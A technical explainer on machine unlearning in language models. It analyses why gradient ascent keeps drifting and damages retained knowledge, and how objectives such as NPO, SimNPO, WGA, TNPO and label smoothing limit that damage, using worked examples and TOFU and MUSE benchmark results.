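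The optimizer also matters. Zhang and colleagues ran their language-model experiments with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. The size of a step then depends less on the size of the gradient than on whether it keeps pointing in the same direction. If the ascent gradient keeps its direction after the model has lost the answer, AdamW will keep taking steps of nearly full size.

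AdamW also includes weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero and could in principle stop the drift. But with the settings in those experiments, it removes only a ten-millionth of each weight per step. A weight moving by the full learning rate each step would have to reach a size of about 100 before the two effects balanced, and the weights of a language model are usually well below 1. The learning-rate schedule did slow those runs, because it steadily reduced the step size after the first pass through the data. A run like this can therefore look as if it has settled only because its steps have become very small.

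### Growth inside the network

If the logits keep moving apart, something inside the model has to grow. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) works out what grows in feedforward networks, which pass their input through a series of layers without the attention mechanism of a language model.

They first show that if the loss grows without limit, so do the logits. The loss on a token is at most the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit, plus the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that logarithm is 10.8, so a loss of 60 on a single token requires a gap of at least 49. In the example above, a gap of 11 was enough to reduce the probability of "historical" to 0.002 percent.

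The logits are the product of the output layer's weights *W* and the activation *a* that enters that layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is

$$\nabla_W\left(-\log p_y\right) = (p - e_y)\,a^{\top},$$

where *e*ᵧ is the one-hot vector for the target. If the activation stays within some fixed limit, the logits can grow only if the weights do, so the weights grow without limit. If the activation has no such limit, the gradient doesn't have one either, because its other factor, *p* − *e*ᵧ, stays near full size. Garg and colleagues prove that one of these two things must happen, provided that the loss does in fact go to infinity. They argue that the growth can then spread backward to earlier layers.

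Most current language models rescale the final activation to a roughly fixed length just before the output layer. In these models, the loss can grow without limit only if the output weights or the rescaling parameters grow. If a developer freezes both, the logits are bounded and so is the loss, though the limit may be far too high to protect the model.

Garg and colleagues measured how the gradient grew while unlearning 10 percent of the TOFU authors from the small open model Phi-1.5. They used gradient difference and trained only adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's frozen weights. Over 1,000 iterations, the size of the gradient rose to about 100,000, with much stronger growth in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers. It stayed between 10 and 100 when a sine function kept the adapters' values within fixed limits.

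The retain term in this run did not prevent the growth. Its gradient also has the form *p* minus a one-hot vector, so it is small while the model still predicts the retain set well and increases only after damage has begun. It opposes the ascent only where a change affects the retain examples.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* seems to contradict this. It tracked about 60 steps of plain ascent on the 5 percent TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, using the G-effect, a gradient-based estimate of how much each step changes the model's performance. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. After that, the estimate was close to zero in every part of the model except the output layer, and the paper calls this "empirical convergence".

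The two results can be reconciled because the estimate multiplies two gradients together, so it can be near zero while the weights are still moving. Rescaling may also contribute, since a weight change of a given size alters the rescaled activation less once the activations inside the model have become very large. Growth should continue in the output layer if the activation entering it has a fixed length. The inner layers of a language model may therefore stall, but in this run they did so only after most of the damage was done.

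### The factor of 1/*p*

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* also explains the damage in a way that seems to conflict with the argument so far. It writes the gradient of gradient ascent's loss on a single token as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_y = \frac{1}{p_y}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_y$$

and names the factor 1/*p* the inverse confidence. As the model forgets a token, *p* shrinks and 1/*p* explodes. The paper considers this factor mainly responsible for excessive unlearning. After eight steps of the three-token example, 1/*p* is about 55,000, yet the logit gradient never exceeds √2.

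Both descriptions are correct, because they describe the same gradient. The other factor, the gradient of *p* itself, shrinks as fast as 1/*p* grows. For the target's own logit,

$$\frac{1}{p_y}\cdot\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_y} = \frac{1}{p_y}\cdot p_y\,(1-p_y) = 1-p_y.$$

In the example, multiplying 55,000 by a derivative of about 0.000018 gives almost exactly 1. The result is positive because the formula is the derivative of log *p*, not of the loss −log *p*.

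The factor 1/*p* therefore can't account for gradients of 100,000 like those Garg and colleagues measured. That growth must come from the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, which depend on the activations and on the other weights in the network.

The inverse-confidence account is right that ascent concentrates on the wrong tokens. Suppose a batch contains one token that the model still predicts with 90 percent probability and another whose probability has fallen to 0.01 percent. The push on the first token's logit is 0.1 and the push on the second's is almost 1, so the push is about ten times as large on the token that needs no more unlearning. The 1/*p* factor alone would give a ratio of 9,000, which greatly overstates the imbalance. But even a tenfold imbalance is in the wrong direction, which explains why the paper's remedy makes the push fade as the model forgets,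 by weighting each token by a power of its current probability.

### When one step is enough

*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) appears to contradict this argument. It proves that gradient ascent can successfully unlearn a training example in linear classifiers and in two-layer networks whose first layer uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

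Unlearning succeeds here if it yields a model close to a retrained one. Earlier work had shown that long training pushes these classifiers toward solutions of a margin-maximization problem, where the goal is to find the smallest weights that classify every example correctly by a fixed margin. Retraining without one example would lead to a solution of the same problem for the remaining examples. Melamed and colleagues therefore require the unlearned weights to point in nearly the same direction as an approximate solution for the remaining data. The length of the weights doesn't matter, because in these networks it only scales the output.

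A linear classifier shows why ascent can achieve this. At a solution, the weights are a sum with one term for each training example,

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i,$$

where *x*ᵢ is the input, *y*ᵢ is its label (1 or −1), and λᵢ ≥ 0 is the weight that the solution gives to that example. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of that example's own term, *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. If the step has the right size, it removes the term completely and leaves the others alone.

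In the simplest case, the inputs all have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal, so every λᵢ equals 1. With the logistic loss, a single ascent step of size 3.72 reduces the coefficient of the chosen example from 1 to 0, which gives the solution for the remaining data. A second step of the same size takes the coefficient to −1.86, a third to −5.08 and a fourth to −8.77. After that it falls by about 3.72 per step, which is the linear drift that Zhang and colleagues describe.

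The two theorems are therefore compatible. Both assume near-orthogonality, but Melamed and colleagues analyse a single ascent step of a carefully chosen size, while Zhang and colleagues analyse the same kind of step repeated without end.

The positive result also depends on knowing the right step size, which here depends on the coefficient λ and on how well the model fits the example. Nobody knows the right step size for a passage in a language model's training data, and language models are not trained to a solution of this kind. Choosing the step size is another form of the early-stopping problem. The theorem still supports the original intuition behind gradient ascent, that a limited amount of it can undo an example's contribution, and is consistent with the mild early results of Jang and colleagues.

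The same example shows that endless drift doesn't have to damage anything else. The inputs are orthogonal, so the classifier's outputs for the remaining examples stay exactly the same even as the coefficient of the forgotten one goes to minus infinity. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover retained examples. Drift harms them only if ascent moves the weights in a direction that also changes the model's predictions for them, and in a language model nearly all text passes through the same weights.

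## Why unlearning one subject damages others

A language model stores different facts in overlapping sets of weights, so gradient ascent on questions about Carmen Montenegro also changes weights that the model uses to answer questions about other authors and to write ordinary sentences. The damage to other knowledge depends on how far it relies on the same weights in the same way as the unlearned facts, which researchers can estimate by comparing gradients.

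### How one update changes the loss on other text

Let *g*_forget be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and *g*_other the gradient of the loss on some other text. One ascent step of size η adds η*g*_forget to the weights. If the step is small, the loss on the other text changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} \;\approx\; \eta\,\langle g_{\text{forget}},\, g_{\text{other}}\rangle .$$

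The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Forgetting one text raises the loss on the other if the inner product is positive, leaves it unchanged to first order if it is zero, and lowers it if it is negative. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, recompute this quantity at every step of gradient ascent to find which requests do the most damage.

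A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions, represents each question by two numbers, and computes the logit of the right answer by multiplying those numbers by its two weights and adding the results. The wrong answer always has a logit of 0, and both weights start at 1. We run ascent on one question only, with a step size of 1:

| Question | Input | Gradient of its loss | Predicted rise in loss, first step | Actual rise, first step | Probability of right answer, at start | Probability after 8 steps |
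|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To forget | (1, 0) | (−0.269, 0) | 0.072 | 0.080 | 73% | 2% |
| Near-target | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.158, −0.119) | 0.043 | 0.046 | 80% | 9% |
| Unrelated | (0, 1) | (0, −0.269) | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

Gradient ascent lowers the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. The unrelated question depends only on the second weight, so it is unaffected however long the run continues. The near-target question depends mostly on the first weight, so the model becomes almost as unlikely to answer it correctly as the question we wanted it to forget. Because the gradient from the forgotten question never fades, the near-target logit keeps falling, eventually by about 0.8 per step.

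In a language model's output layer, the gradient for one token is the error vector *p* − *e*ᵧ times the activation *a*. The inner product for two tokens therefore splits into two factors:

$$\langle g, g' \rangle = \big[(p-e_y)\cdot(p'-e_{y'})\big]\,\big[a\cdot a'\big].$$

If the two activations are orthogonal, the tokens can't interfere in that layer. This suggests that ascent should do the most damage to knowledge that the model represents similarly to the forget set.

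In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) prove a version of this for linear regression. After ascent on one deleted point, the squared error on a retained point exceeds the error after retraining by an amount proportional to the square of the inner product between the two inputs, apart from terms that shrink as the dataset grows. The square appears because the noise in the two points is nearly independent, so an update is about as likely to correct the retained prediction as to worsen it. These effects cancel on average, but the extra spread in the predictions remains. They also found the pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits, where unlearning the digit 9 reduced accuracy most on the digits that the model represented most like a 9.

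In language models, damage also decreases with distance from the forget set. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found this pattern in every setting on Llama-3.1-8B, but gradient ascent still greatly increased perplexity on many of the evaluation texts. The most damaging of its 100 forget sets did 2.15 times as much damage as the least damaging. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured distance between activations and found that the closest retain examples changed most after unlearning. *GONE* (2026) reports a 10 percent gap in answer probability between the retained facts most and least similar to the forget set. Those probabilities were measured after unlearning, so part of the gap may have existed before.

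### The G-effect

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* turned the inner product into a measuring tool. At step *t*, the G-effect of an unlearning loss on a dataset *D* is

$$e^{(t)} = \nabla_\theta R(D;\theta^{(t)})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where *R* is the ordinary prediction loss. Training moves against the gradient of the unlearning loss, so a negative G-effect means that the step makes predictions on *D* worse. A good method would have a strongly negative value on the forget set and a value of zero or more on everything else.

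*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* calculated the dot product of the unlearning-loss and prediction-loss gradients during the run of about 60 ascent steps on Llama-2-7B, with 5 percent of the TOFU authors as the forget set. On the forget set, the dot product fell from about 0 to about −350,000. For plain ascent, the unlearning loss is the prediction loss with its sign flipped, so the dot product is minus the squared length of the forget gradient. That length must therefore have reached about 590. An ordinary gradient step at the run's learning rate of 0.00001 would then have raised the forget loss by about 3.5. The actual steps differed because the run used AdamW and capped the gradient's length.

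The G-effect on other data followed the same course and reached a similar size. At that stage, ascent was no longer selective, because an update that raised the forget loss raised the loss on other data by about as much or more. Before about step 20, when G-effect values were only in the hundreds, the improvement in forgetting could exceed the damage to other data.

The G-effect values were much larger in the first third of the network's layers than in the middle and deep layers, though the output layer's was also large. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* concludes that ascent distorts general knowledge stored in the shallow layers. That is possible, but the measurement doesn't show what those layers store. Every later layer depends on the output of the early ones, so gradients in the early layers could overlap simply because all text passes through them. The G-effect is also a first-order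 estimate, which is crude at the steps where the loss changes fastest.

### When the forget set resembles the retain set

Gradients overlap partly because the data overlap. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that this is the main reason ascent fails to reproduce a retrained model. They start with a forget set chosen at random from the training data. To a retrained model, these are just new examples from a familiar source, like a test set. Its accuracy on *n* forgotten examples should therefore be close to its test accuracy, and they prove that

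$$P\big(\,|\text{test accuracy} - \text{forget accuracy}| \ge \varepsilon\,\big) \;\le\; 2\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 400 forgotten examples, the probability of a gap of 10 percentage points or more is at most 2*e*⁻⁸, or about 0.0007, so a retrained model with 90 percent test accuracy will almost certainly get more than 80 percent of the forgotten examples right. A model that gets none of them right after gradient ascent does not match the retrained model.

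Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also say that lowering accuracy on a random forget set inevitably harms test accuracy, but the lemma doesn't prove this. Its bound holds for a model that is independent of the forgotten examples, such as one retrained without them. An unlearned model has trained on those examples, so in principle it could lose accuracy on them without losing it elsewhere.

Their second argument concerns descent-ascent, which is essentially gradient difference. They analyse it in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, using an exponential loss because it is easier to solve. In the simplest case, each group of examples has its own weight, and all the examples in the group pull that weight in the same direction.

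Suppose there are 900 examples to retain and 100 to forget, and one group supplies 100 of the retained examples and 10 of the forgotten ones. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the paper's formulas give that group a weight of 1.807 in the original model and 1.813 after retraining on only the retained examples. The weight rises slightly because the group's share of the data grows from 11.0 to 11.1 percent. Descent-ascent instead lowers the weight to 0.606. Because the weight moves in the wrong direction from the first step, stopping early at any point still gives a worse result than leaving the original model unchanged.

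Each loss is an average over its own set, so a forgotten example has a weight of 1/100 and a retained one has a weight of 1/900. The 10 forgotten examples therefore cancel the effect of 90 retained examples that look just like them. To get the direction right, we would have to scale the ascent term down to about 1 percent of its size.

The result doesn't hold for every forget set. In this example, descent-ascent moves away from the retrained solution if the forget set includes between 2 and 11 of the group's examples. With only one, it moves slightly toward the retrained solution. With 12 or more, it also starts in the right direction, but the objective has no minimum, so the weight passes the retrained value and keeps falling, although early stopping could work in this case.

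Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also show that later training on the retain set can't always repair the damage. They trained a small nonlinear classifier on 14 examples, four of them identical, then used gradient ascent to unlearn two of those four. Because the examples were identical, ascent on two cancelled descent on the other two, as if all four had been removed. The classifier ended at a boundary that gets 10 of the 12 remaining examples right, whereas retraining on those 12 gets 11. That boundary is a local minimum, so fine-tuning may never leave it.

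The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a compact image classifier called ResNet-9. They covered nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. Some sets were random, and others contained images with an especially strong shared influence on the model's predictions. For each combination of settings, the researchers trained 100 unlearned models and compared their confidence in classifying each image with that of 100 retrained models.

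Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Some ascent runs successfully unlearned 10 random images, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which a developer couldn't identify without the retrained models. No run showed any sign of unlearning one set of highly influential images. Some descent-ascent runs unlearned another set of 100 images, but they took about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

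These tests support the claim that some forget sets are much harder to unlearn than others. They are weaker evidence that correlation with the retain set is the cause, because influential images may be hard to forget for other reasons. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only simple models, and they leave open which correlations do the most harm.

None of their experiments used a language model, and the results apply to some unlearning tasks better than others. The lemma fits a request to remove scattered documents that resemble the rest of the training data, provided that the goal is to match a retrained model. It fits TOFU poorly because the forget set there consists of whole authors whom a retrained model has never encountered, so an unlearned model should have poor accuracy on them. The 400 questions in the 10 percent task also concern only 20 authors.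 If we count authors as the independent examples, the bound for a gap of 10 points is 1.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. When the goal is to erase hazardous knowledge, failing to match the retrained model's accuracy isn't a fault.

The cancellation in the logistic example should carry over better. If the same sentence appears in a forgotten article and a retained one, ascent on one copy opposes descent on the other. The image experiments can't show how often this happens in real unlearning requests or how much damage it does.

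### Common words in the forget text

Even texts on unrelated subjects share common words. An answer that gives an invented author's birthplace also contains words like "the", "was" and "in". Gradient ascent on the whole answer makes all of its words less likely, although only the name of the city needs to be unlearned.

In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) tested whether NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, does less damage when applied only to the unwanted words in each forget-set answer. They used ChatGPT to separate these from the general words. On the 5 percent TOFU task, ordinary NPO lowered model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Applying it only to the unwanted words still lowered utility by 74 percent, from 0.76 to about 0.20.

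Common words therefore account for only a small part of the damage in that run. The loss on the general words rose even though the model was no longer being trained to forget them. This is what we would expect from gradient overlap, since the words in one answer depend on many of the same activations. Adding an ordinary training loss on the general words kept their loss low and considerably slowed the decline in utility, but did not stop it.

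The effect could be larger for gradient ascent, which pushes harder on a common word as the model gets worse at predicting it. Zhou and colleagues found that restricting ascent to the unwanted words usually preserved more utility, which is consistent with this.

### Requests to forget what the model never learned

Someone who asks a company to delete their personal details can't see which of them the model was trained on, so the request may include details that were never in the training data. Kim and colleagues reproduced this situation with 20 TOFU authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten facts about each of the 20 and held back another five, and they trained it on all the facts about the other 180 authors.

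They then compared two runs of plain gradient ascent. The first request covered five of the ten learned facts about each target author. The second covered the same five and added the five that the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer:

| Questions | Before unlearning | After 60 steps, learned facts only | After 60 steps, with never-learned facts added |
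|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the request | 99.5% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| Learned facts left out of the request | 99.6% | 62.4% | 38.2% |
| The 180 other invented authors | 99.5% | 65.8% | 41.2% |
| Real authors | 5.8% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

Adding the unknown facts hardly improved the intended forgetting, but it lowered the model's confidence on the other invented authors by another 25 percentage points. The written answers about those authors suffered much less, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.64 after the first run and 0.61 after the second. The extra damage was therefore mainly to the model's confidence, at least by step 60.

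The formula for the gradient suggests why trying to unlearn facts the model never learned is so harmful. Ascent starts slowly on a memorized answer, but an answer the model has never seen has a low probability, so its gradient is close to full size from the start. The model also has no stored fact for those updates to act on. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient for never-learned facts had a much larger inner product with the retain gradient than the gradient for learned facts did.

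They also compared three ways of writing a forget set without access to the training data. The baseline retain loss was 0.45, and the cosine in the table measures how closely the gradient of the unknown facts lines up with the retain gradient, with 1 meaning the same direction:

| How the forget set was written | Share of facts the model had not learned | Cosine with retain gradient | Rise in retain loss |
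|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall of facts by a language model | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
| The procedure of an existing benchmark, RWKU | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| CONFS, which asks the target model what it knows | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The order is the same in every column. But there are only three forget sets, and they also differ in ways other than their share of unknown facts, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage that share caused.

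In the same measurements, a first ascent step on facts the model had learned, from the RWKU and CONFS sets, would raise the retain loss by only about 3 percent as much as the forget loss. Later in a run, by contrast, the two effects were about equal, as measured by the G-effect. One likely explanation is that a fact the model has already forgotten resembles one it never knew. Ascent still pushes on it at full strength, but the gradient no longer has a part specific to that fact. On this view, because ascent never stops pushing, the run lasts longer and each later step is less selective.

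### Does a harmless direction exist?

A defender of ascent could reply that overlap is a reason to choose the update more carefully. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* argues geometrically that, unless the forget and retain gradients point in the same direction, some change to the weights will raise the forget loss without raising the retain loss. Plain ascent does not find this change because it uses only the forget gradient.

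Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out exactly when such a step exists, to first order. Let φ be the angle between the two gradients. Let *q* be the amount of forgetting we demand from a step, as a fraction of what plain ascent would achieve with a step of the same length. Their condition for unavoidable damage can be written as

$$\cos\varphi \;>\; \sqrt{1-q^2}.$$

If we require half the forgetting of plain ascent, damage is unavoidable only when the cosine exceeds 0.87. If we require 90 percent, the threshold drops to 0.44. Even for the free-recall set, with its cosine of 0.84, a harmless step could achieve up to 54 percent of plain ascent's forgetting. The reply is therefore right about a single step, and methods that filter each update before applying it are based on this result.

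Protecting many questions at once is harder than protecting one. In the two-weight model, lowering the first weight by 0.6 and raising the second by 0.8 lowers the forgotten question's logit by 0.6 and leaves the near-target question's logit unchanged. But the same update lowers the logit of a second near-target question, with input (0.8, −0.6), by 0.96, which is more than the forgotten question's logit falls. No other update can lower the forgotten question's logit without lowering at least one of the near-target logits. The two near-target inputs add up to (1.6, 0), so if neither of their logits falls, the first weight can't fall, and so the forgotten question's logit can't either.

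A language model has billions of weights and so far more ways to adjust them, but it also learned from trillions of tokens. The condition in *How Hard Can It Be?* protects only the average loss on the retain set, which can stay level while some examples get worse and others improve. The condition also applies to only one small step. The gradients change as the weights move, so a model owner has to recheck it throughout the run.

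Unlearning may damage related knowledge even when the retain set is perfectly protected. Dolgova and Stich studied a different unlearning method, which trains a classifier on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. For a logistic regression model with at least as many weights as examples, they prove that training on the entire retain set can restore the retrained model's average predictions for every retained example. On new examples, an error remains wherever the input has a component in the directions spanned by the forget set. A developer who tested only the retain set could therefore miss worse answers to questions close to the forgotten subject.

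## Objectives that limit the ascent at the output

Gradient ascent damages a model because its updates stay large after the model has forgotten the unwanted answer, and because they change weights that other knowledge depends on. Most remedies keep a loss on the model's output and address one of these problems. Some shrink the updates as the unwanted answer becomes unlikely. Others train the model to give a different response, restrict how far the weights can move, or add training on the behaviour that should stay.

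### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a shortened form of DPO, the method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For an answer *y*, let

$$r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This ratio is 1 before training. A value of 0.01 means that the answer is now a hundred times less likely than it was. DPO minimizes

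$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r(y_{\text{preferred}}) - \beta \log r(y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\Big],$$

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), and the setting β > 0 controls how soon the loss levels off once the two answers have moved apart.

An unlearning request supplies only the answer to reject. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the preferred answer from the formula and doubled what was left:

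$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big].$$

This loss can't fall below zero, whereas the loss of gradient ascent has no lower limit. The gradient shows the practical difference:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta}+1}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

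The second factor is the gradient of plain ascent. NPO multiplies it by a weight that equals 1 at the start, thanks to the doubling, and approaches 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. How quickly it does so depends heavily on β:

| Answer's probability relative to the original (*r*) | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
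| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Once an answer is a hundred times less likely than it was before unlearning, NPO's gradient at β = 1 is only a small fraction of plain gradient ascent's. At β = 0.1, it is still 77 percent as large. As β approaches zero, this fraction approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The fading weight reduces how far the model drifts. Once *r* is small, the weight is about 2*r*^β. If each step lowers the log-probability of the answer in proportion to that weight, doubling the number of steps divides *r* by only about 2^(1/β), which is 2 at β = 1 and 1,024 at β = 0.1. Plain ascent lowers the log-probability by a fixed amount per step, so doubling the steps squares *r*, for example from 0.0001 to 0.00000001. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the two-class logistic regression where ascent drifts linearly, NPO drifts logarithmically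 if the step size is at most 1.

### What NPO achieved on TOFU

NPO was a clear advance in 2024. Zhang and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes through the forget set, with and without a retain term, and averaged five runs. When forgetting 5 percent of the invented authors, only the NPO variants reached a forget quality above 0.05. At 10 percent, NPO with a cross-entropy retain term was the only method that maintained both meaningful forget quality and good model utility. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong facts, roughly as a retrained model would.

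They then made the task much larger. With the retain term weighted 5 times as heavily as the forget term, NPO passed the 0.05 threshold while forgetting half of the authors, and with a weight of 12 it passed while forgetting 90 percent. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

Some of this depends on how the results were selected. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at the pass where its forget quality peaked, which can only be found with a retrained model. The choice of pass matters less for NPO than for ascent, because NPO's forget quality reached a plateau and stayed there. Still, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* reported much worse results for NPO on the 10 percent task, using five passes, different tuning and a KL retain term. Forget quality was about 0.000005, and utility fell from 0.63 to 0.51.

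Model utility can also understate the damage from unlearning. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) reports that NPO lowered utility from 0.62 to 0.57 on the 5 percent task. Yet the average probability of the right answer to questions about the other invented authors fell from 0.99 to 0.51. Small gains on questions about real authors and world facts partly offset that loss in the combined score.

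### Why answer length matters

NPO's weight depends on the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose training has lowered every token's probability to 90 percent of its original value. A 10-token answer then has *r* = 0.35 and, at β = 1, a weight of 0.52. A 50-token answer has *r* = 0.005 and a weight of 0.01, so NPO has nearly stopped training on it, even though its tokens have changed no more than the short answer's. A small β reduces this effect. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.74.

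Length has the opposite effect at the start of training. All the weights equal 1 then, and an answer's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so long answers tend to dominate the update. Fan and colleagues argue that this is wasteful because long answers are often easier to unlearn. On the 5 percent TOFU task, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half. Both values are far above 0.05, so they are weak evidence that NPO handles short answers badly.

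Fan and colleagues make a stronger argument about memorization. If the original model gave one answer with 90 percent probability and another with 1 percent, and training has lowered both to 0.9 percent, then NPO's weight at β = 1 is 0.02 for the first answer and 0.95 for the second. NPO therefore pushes almost fifty times as hard on the answer that the original model had barely memorized. They found that NPO's forget quality on strongly memorized answers was close to zero.

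NPO's weights start at 1 and most stay close to 1 during the first pass, so it behaves much like plain ascent at first. Fan and colleagues observed that much of the loss in utility happens in the early passes, before the weights have fallen far enough to prevent it.

SimNPO, their alternative, removes the original model from the formula and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, |*y*|:

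$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

The margin γ demands stronger suppression, and Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero because larger values cost utility. If *m* is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the weight on the ascent gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2m^{\beta}}{1+m^{\beta}}.$$

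The weight no longer depends on how likely an answer was under the original model, so an answer that already has a low probability gets a small weight from the first step. Training also no longer needs a frozen copy of the original model. Dividing by |*y*| stops long answers from dominating the batch.

Fan and colleagues checked both problems in a small GPT-2 model trained on artificial sequences, which let them set the length and the amount of exposure exactly. Before NPO matched a retrained model on the short sequences it was meant to unlearn, it did more damage to the retained sequences than SimNPO did. NPO also left a wider gap between sequences the model had trained on and sequences outside its training data.

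SimNPO's gains over NPO on real benchmarks vary. On TOFU's 5 percent task, SimNPO raised forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99 but barely changed utility, which went from 0.57 to 0.58. The difference in retained knowledge was large on MUSE's Harry Potter task, where the score on questions about the retain set fell from 67 before unlearning to 48 with SimNPO and 24 with NPO. On the BBC articles, this score fell from 54 to 40 with SimNPO and 38 with NPO, and SimNPO forgot more.

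### Weighting each token

SimNPO still assigns one weight to a whole answer. An answer about Carmen Montenegro may contain a genre that the model has already forgotten and a birthplace that it still remembers perfectly, and the two need different treatment. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, therefore multiplies the ascent term for each token by a power of that token's current probability:

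$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,\log p_i\right].$$

Training has to treat the factor *p*^α as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise this loss would be lowest at *p* = *e*^(−1/α), which is 82 percent for α = 5, and the model would not forget.

With the factor held constant, the push on a token's logit is *p*^α(1 − *p*). At α = 5, the value used on the 1 and 5 percent TOFU tasks, the push is largest when the token has a probability of 83 percent. It is about a quarter as strong at 50 percent and almost zero at 10 percent. WGA is in effect automatic early stopping for each token separately, and the paper describes it in similar terms.

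Token-wise NPO (TNPO), from the same paper, keeps NPO's weight but computes the ratio *r* for each token. Measurements of which answers NPO favours motivated this change. NPO usefully tends to give large weights to answers whose removal does little harm to other knowledge. But those answers also contribute less to forgetting, and some answers whose removal is harmful still receive moderate weights.

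The table shows results on the 10 percent TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, where every method also had a KL retain term. The extraction scores measure how much of the original answers the model still holds:

| Method | Extraction score, authors to keep | Extraction score, authors to forget | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
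| NPO | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TNPO | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| WGA | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.62 |

These are large improvements in erasing knowledge. WGA forgets almost everything it should and retains five times as much as NPO about the authors it should remember. But none of the four methods came close to matching the retrained model. Their forget quality scores were all below 0.00001, and WGA's was lower than NPO's. The paper aims for full removal, so matching the retrained model was not its main test.

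*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar loss by replacing the frozen original model's probability in NPO with one minus the current model's own probability for the token. At β = 1, the resulting weight is *p*, as in WGA with α = 1. Since *p* times the gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p*, this amounts to minimizing the probability itself. A probability can't go below zero, and reducing it from 1 percent to 0.01 percent barely lowers this loss, whereas in plain ascent that reduction lowers the loss as much as going from 100 percent to 1 percent.

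### Giving the model something else to say

All of these losses specify what the model should stop saying but not what it should say instead, so the softmax tends to shift the lost probability to whatever is already most likely. Training the model to answer "I don't know" specifies a replacement, but models trained this way often start refusing ordinary questions too. Researchers have tried less rigid replacements.

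In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), Pang, Zheng and colleagues pair each text in the forget set with several harmless texts on similar subjects, taken from the retain set or generated by GPT-4o-mini. A smoothing rate sets the coefficient each text gets in training. A negative coefficient means gradient ascent, and a positive one means ordinary training. With two harmless texts and a rate of −0.3, the unwanted text gets −1.2 and each harmless text gets +0.1. A rate of zero gives plain ascent, and a positive rate spreads some of the ascent over the harmless texts.

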